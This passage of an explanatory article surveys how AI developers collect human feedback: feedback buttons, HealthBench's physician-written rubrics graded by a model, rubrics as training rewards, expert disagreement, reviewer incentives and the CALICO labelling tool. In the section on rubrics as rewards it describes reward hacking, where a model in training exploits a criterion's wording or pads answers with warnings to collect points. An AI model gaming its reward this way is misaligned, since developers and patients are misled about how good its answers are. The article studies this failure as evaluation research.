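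Acceptance avoids most of this problem because every suggestion on the screen gets some response. But a rejection is ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who is still reading or has left the desk is therefore counted as rejecting the suggestion. Acceptance is also no use for a chatbot whose answers people simply read. And, as with clicks on search results, people can choose only from what the software shows them.

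Programmers' later edits to a suggestion come closest to showing whether it was useful, but the product's developer has to wait for them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that, with a new Copilot model, the acceptance rate rose by 12% and the number of characters that programmers accepted and kept rose by 20%. A bracket and a long function count equally toward the acceptance rate, whereas longer suggestions add more to the number of kept characters if programmers keep them.

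Users' next messages are another source of feedback. In the Google study, a language model found satisfaction or frustration in the next message in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most of it was frustration, and the model's label matched the researchers' in 75% of the cases they checked. Like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a complaint reflects what the user believes, and Nam and colleagues note that people can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand.

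### Who uses the buttons, and what they want from them

*Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023, when the service was six months old. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had already worked with AI or data science tools. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. The researchers had looked for people who gave feedback, so these figures overstate how common feedback is. The buttons seem to appeal most to frequent users who know something about AI. It would be worth repeating the survey now that more than a billion people use AI.

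Users rarely explain in conversation what was wrong with an answer, either. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, often as brief as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and found four obstacles to giving feedback. Users lacked a shared understanding with the chatbot, had difficulty checking its answers, struggled to put the problem into words, and were unsure how much detail to give. The researchers then built an interface with six aids to address these obstacles. The 20 people who tried it gave better and more frequent feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

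*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) is about the design of feedback buttons. The researchers worked with the shopping site eBay and found that 32 of 40 popular AI products collected feedback. They had 24 eBay staff assess some of these products and tested their own design with 13 eBay customers.

The customers mostly preferred thumbs to five stars, which one said had "too many shades of gray". They liked a short list of common problems to tick, an optional box for details and a thank-you message, which made some think the company would take their comments seriously. Most weren't worried about sending their user ID, and some wanted the company to be able to contact them. But few expected it to collect other data, such as their location or past purchases, and some wanted to know who else would see their feedback. In some existing products,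 the privacy notice appeared only after users had submitted their vote.

Frik and colleagues found that customers disagreed about whether a thumb under an answer rated that answer or the whole feature, so the same click could mean different things. When customers imagined a serious problem, such as harmful content, some looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs. A developer who trains only on thumbs may therefore miss some of the worst failures. The researchers recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" option.

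Giving feedback may also change what people think of a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 107 people checked software that marked faces in photographs. Some only said whether it was right, while others also corrected its mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes. The software was right 80% of the time throughout, but those who made corrections were more inclined to think it had got worse.

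In the new experiment, correcting objective mistakes made no statistically significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy. The only significant difference was in perceived change over time. The researchers still conclude that correcting such mistakes lowers trust and perceived accuracy, which their earlier study had found but these tests don't establish. Telling people that the software was learning from their feedback made no detectable difference.

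The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the words behind each decision. Some people corrected the choice of words, which is partly a matter of opinion, but this had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity, but the tasks also differed in material, length and the kind of correction, so other explanations are possible. In both experiments, people thought the software was becoming more accurate, whether or not they had given feedback, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

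## HealthBench: experts write the criteria and a model does the marking

To learn what was wrong with a chatbot's answer, a developer needs more than a thumbs-down or a ranking. The developer can ask people to write the reasons for their judgements as rules, then have a model apply those rules to any number of answers. A list of such rules, often with points attached, is called a rubric.

Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, was an early form of this. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced people's rankings of which answer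 was less harmful, though people still ranked answers for helpfulness.

Principles that have to cover every conversation, such as "Choose the less harmful answer", are too general to determine what a model should say to someone who has forgotten to take a tablet. Somebody who knows the drug has to write criteria for that particular question. OpenAI hired physicians to write criteria of this kind for HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots handle health questions.

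### Marking one answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries developed, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages (The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*).

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer earning 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another of an answer losing 8 for recommending a double dose of the anti-clotting drug warfarin after a missed dose. The study used about 3,500 of the questions, which had a median of 12 criteria each. About 30% of the criteria described something a good answer should avoid.

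The score for an answer is

(sum of the points for every criterion it meets) / (sum of all the positive points).

Suppose someone forgot yesterday's warfarin and asks whether to take two tablets today. A chatbot replies: "Take one tablet, not two. A missed dose never matters, so you don't need to tell anyone." With four invented criteria, the marking would look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
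|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to take a double dose | 8 | yes | 8 |
| Advises telling the clinic that monitors the treatment | 5 | no | 0 |
| Explains that too much warfarin can cause bleeding | 3 | no | 0 |
| Claims that a missed dose never matters | −6 | yes | −6 |

The answer scores 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. Removing its second sentence would raise the score to 50%, and also telling the person to go to the clinic would raise it to 81%. An answer can score below zero if it loses more points for mistakes than it gains for what it gets right.

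Marking a single model on the whole test takes 48,562 such decisions. At a minute each, a physician would need more than 800 hours, and a developer may want to test a new version every week. OpenAI therefore had its model GPT-4.1 do the marking.

### Does the model mark like a physician?

OpenAI also had physicians mark a sample of answers. They made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.37, which is not high for a yes-or-no question.

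OpenAI compared the model with the physicians using macro F1. Each verdict, "met" or "not met", has its own F1 score, which combines how often the marker is right when giving that verdict with the share of cases deserving it that the marker finds. Macro F1 is the average of the two verdicts' scores, so a marker can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Someone who marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44, because they would never find a failure.

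GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples, it scored 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. So the model agreed slightly more closely with a typical physician than another physician did.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the test covered only the 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one. In *MeditronFO* (2026), another model, Gemma 4, did about as well as GPT-4.1 on the same test, scoring 0.698 against the physicians' 0.672, but it marked the conversation-specific criteria more leniently. Two markers can therefore both pass the test and still give the same answer different scores, and *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same marker has graded them.

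### Scores in 2026, and the successor

In 2025 OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its reasoning model o3 (OpenAI). Scores have hardly moved since, as the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show:

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted for length | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
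| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. It takes off 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 loses 1.9 points and GPT-6 Astra gains 1.4, which reverses their order. The test no longer distinguishes two models well when their ranking depends on this adjustment.

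OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where the remaining differences in score come more from the marking than from the answers. It does not say where the ceiling is. The idea is plausible because physicians disagree, and even an ideal answer will lose points when the marker interprets a criterion differently from the person who wrote it.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which it introduced in April 2026 to test models on tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and it over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5 (Becker's, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). A score of 64.7 is therefore a poor guide to how often a clinician would get a good answer on an ordinary day. But the new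 test does separate the models, and OpenAI says that gains on it have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better. OpenAI still included the original HealthBench in an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

Older rubrics can still be useful for judging weaker systems. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 mark the AI-written summaries above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), and a single overall rating would have hidden this difference. Where a physician had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. It is hard to blame Google for some of the missing points, because HealthBench often gives a chatbot points for asking the person a question first, which a search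 page isn't normally expected to do.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Reinforcement learning works well on mathematics and programming because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but there is no such automatic test for a reply about warfarin. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes using the rubric's score as the reward, and treats the automatic test as a special case, a rubric with one criterion ("matches the correct answer") and a weight of 1.

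Developers often combine rubrics with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers about the missed tablet score 12.5%, 50%, 50% and 81%. The average is 48%, so training makes the last answer much more likely and the first less likely, and barely changes the middle two.

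If only a perfect answer earned a reward, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The word "dense" in the title of Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, refers to rewards that give partial credit, so a model can improve before it has ever given a perfect answer.

Rubrics can help even where an automatic test exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one project in which combining automatic checks for questions with a fixed answer and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would have missed whenever the result was right.

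A model may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without meeting its intent. If the second criterion in the warfarin example said only "mentions the clinic", the sentence "there is no need to ring your clinic" would earn 5 points. A person marking a few answers would notice the problem and apply the criterion as intended. But a model in training produces a great many answers, and training reinforces any that exploit such a gap.

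A model can gain points by writing longer answers, a loophole that OpenAI has measured. It can list every possible warning, side effect and exception, some of which may match the criteria, but this makes the useful sentence hard to find. Negative criteria limit this only when the person who wrote them foresaw the mistake. An answer that called warfarin an antibiotic would lose no points under the four criteria above, because none of them covers that error.

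Reward models trained on rankings also over-reward long answers, but the problem is easier to fix with a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that explicit criteria make the supervision easier to interpret. A developer can see which criterion a bad answer satisfied and rewrite that criterion, whereas a reward model gives only a number.

### When the experts disagree

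Experts who write a rubric may want different things from an answer. The three psychiatrists who disagreed widely about chatbots' mental health answers had first spent 90 minutes practising with their scoring guide and discussing their differences. They then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and correctness, without knowing which of four models had written it. Jafari and colleagues calculated that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers, while the rest came from the psychiatrists themselves and from measurement error.

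The psychiatrists disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. Careless scoring would not produce such a regular pattern. The interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, which it hardly ever did. The other was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested seeing someone who could.

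Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't remove such differences in clinical philosophy. Their evidence is strong for boundaries but weaker for the ratings of harm, because they describe the harm scale in two conflicting ways. They first say that 5 was the best score on every factor, but later say that a higher score meant more harm. The strict psychiatrist's average of 4.73 for severity of harm could therefore mean that this person saw either little harm in the answers or severe harm.

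Borgohain and Mariathas found that which HealthBench physician did the marking accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Physicians disagreed about as often in cases where medicine has no settled answer (13.4%) as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). The rate rose to 28.0% when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

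Some of the disagreement is probably due to individual physicians being inconsistent. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody can say how much. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had classed as atypical, a borderline category, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the psychiatrists judged whether an answer's boundaries were good, while HealthBench's physicians judged whether an answer met a stated criterion. If the psychiatrists had been asked "Does the answer say that it comes from an AI?", they would probably have agreed almost every time, but they would still have disagreed about whether that statement deserved 8 points or none.

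A rubric therefore moves much of the disagreement from marking answers to writing the criteria, where it is harder to see. High agreement between markers shows that a criterion is clear, but not that other experts would have chosen it. A developer can reduce the errors by rewording criteria, supplying missing facts and asking the same person twice. Where clinical philosophies differ, the rubric should record who chose between them.

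### Experts as reviewers of drafts

OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who by June 2026 had reviewed over 700,000 example answers from its models (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). They point out where an answer sounds too confident, misses a warning sign or should send someone to a doctor, and their comments become criteria. Specialist firms such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals to do similar work for AI developers.

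AI answers now often look better than experts' answers. OpenAI asked physicians to answer typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result may explain why companies increasingly ask experts to look for faults in drafts instead of writing the answers themselves.

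One of the two main ways to check a draft is to have a person go through every item and correct it, as the annotators of the Penn Treebank did with a program's tags. This is thorough, but *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's labels on subjective questions shift towards the model's suggestions.

In the second method, people check a sample and use it to estimate the errors in the rest. Agnoli and colleagues used it to test whether the web pages cited in Google's summaries supported the statements they were cited for. A program judged more than 12,000 statements, and people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 81. In 16 of the other 19, the person thought the page supported the statement and the program did not, so the program was too strict. The researchers could then correct the program's overall figure to 56.7% of cited statements supported, without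 reading the rest. This does not correct the individual verdicts, so the method is suitable for estimating a total but not when each label needs to be right.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Reviewing a good draft is dull, and nobody can see how carefully the reviewer reads it. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying for correct results, the obvious remedy, gets ever more expensive as the AI improves. Their proof extends a result that Bastani and Cachon published in 2025.

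In their model, the AI makes a mistake with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of catching a mistake in the simplest version, and effort costs the reviewer ½e². A reviewer who makes no effort accepts every draft and is right with probability 1 − p. If the reviewer earns R for each correct result, effort adds R × p × e to their expected pay, because it makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. The best choice is the value of e that maximises

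R × p × e − ½e², which is e = R × p.

To get a reviewer to catch half of the mistakes, the employer needs R × p = 0.5. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, R has to be 2.5. At 1% it has to be 50, and at 0.1% it has to be 500, even though the reviewer does the same work.

A more complex payment rule might slow this increase, but Yin and colleagues show that no rule based only on accuracy can stop it. Such rules include bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers and ordinary control items. If the AI's drafts are right on 99 out of 100 control items, a reviewer who accepts every draft will pass almost all of them.

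Their remedy is to plant mistakes. For a small share of tasks, the software deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong draft to which it knows the right answer, and pays a bonus b if the reviewer corrects it. If it does this with probability ρ, the reviewer's best effort becomes

e = ρ × b,

which no longer depends on how good the AI is. With 5% of drafts planted and a bonus of 10, the reviewer again catches half of the mistakes. The bonuses cost the employer only 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task on average, twice what the effort costs the reviewer.

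For this to work, reviewers must not be able to tell planted mistakes from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes that people have corrected, since these look natural. The planted mistakes must also be ones that everyone would agree are mistakes. An employer can plant a wrong dose, but could hardly fine one of the psychiatrists for preferring a planted approach to boundaries that the employer considers wrong.

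The model doesn't account for professional pride, which would lead many physicians to read carefully without a bonus. It also doesn't show whether the checking is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, catching half of its mistakes prevents one error per 2,000 tasks, which may matter a lot for drug doses and very little for film reviews.

### CALICO: turning comments into rules

Someone who corrects the same kind of mistake in 50 drafts is in effect applying a rule. Most labelling tools store the corrections but don't update the model's instructions, so the next batch contains the same mistake. CALICO, a system that Yuan and colleagues presented in September 2026, is meant to capture the rule.

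The software is for researchers who already have a codebook, a guide that defines the labels for their data. It turns the codebook into a separate set of instructions for each question, and a language model follows these to label the data. The expert reviews the results and comments in ordinary language, for example that a passing mention of work shouldn't count as personal disclosure. The software condenses the comments into a general rule, shows how the instructions would change, and saves the new version only if the expert approves. Experts can see and edit the instructions without knowing how to write them for a model.

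CALICO can also find rules itself if the expert has already labelled some examples. It compares the model's labels with the expert's, looks for patterns in the mistakes and proposes rules to fix them. Yuan and colleagues tested this on conversations between people and companion chatbots, which two trained coders had labelled for how much the users disclosed about themselves. On new examples, the model's average agreement across four questions rose from 58.5% to 71.5% with the first coder and from 56.1% to 63.5% with the second, though on one question agreement with the first coder fell by 2.3 points.

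These results come from the labelled examples. The researchers did not test the system with users or measure whether written comments improve the labels, so its most distinctive feature is still unproven.

The two coders agreed with each other on only 34.8% of messages when judging how intimate a disclosure was. Yuan and colleagues did not merge their labels into one answer key. They derived separate rules from each coder and tried both sets on 35 new messages:

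| Rules derived from | Agreement with coder A | Agreement with coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Coder B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The sample is small, but the gaps are large. The software had learned what each coder meant by "intimate", including whatever the codebook left undefined. Researchers could use such rules to find where two experts disagree, since a written rule is easier to debate than a column of labels. They would still need to resolve the disagreement before labelling the rest of the data, or publish two sets of labels.
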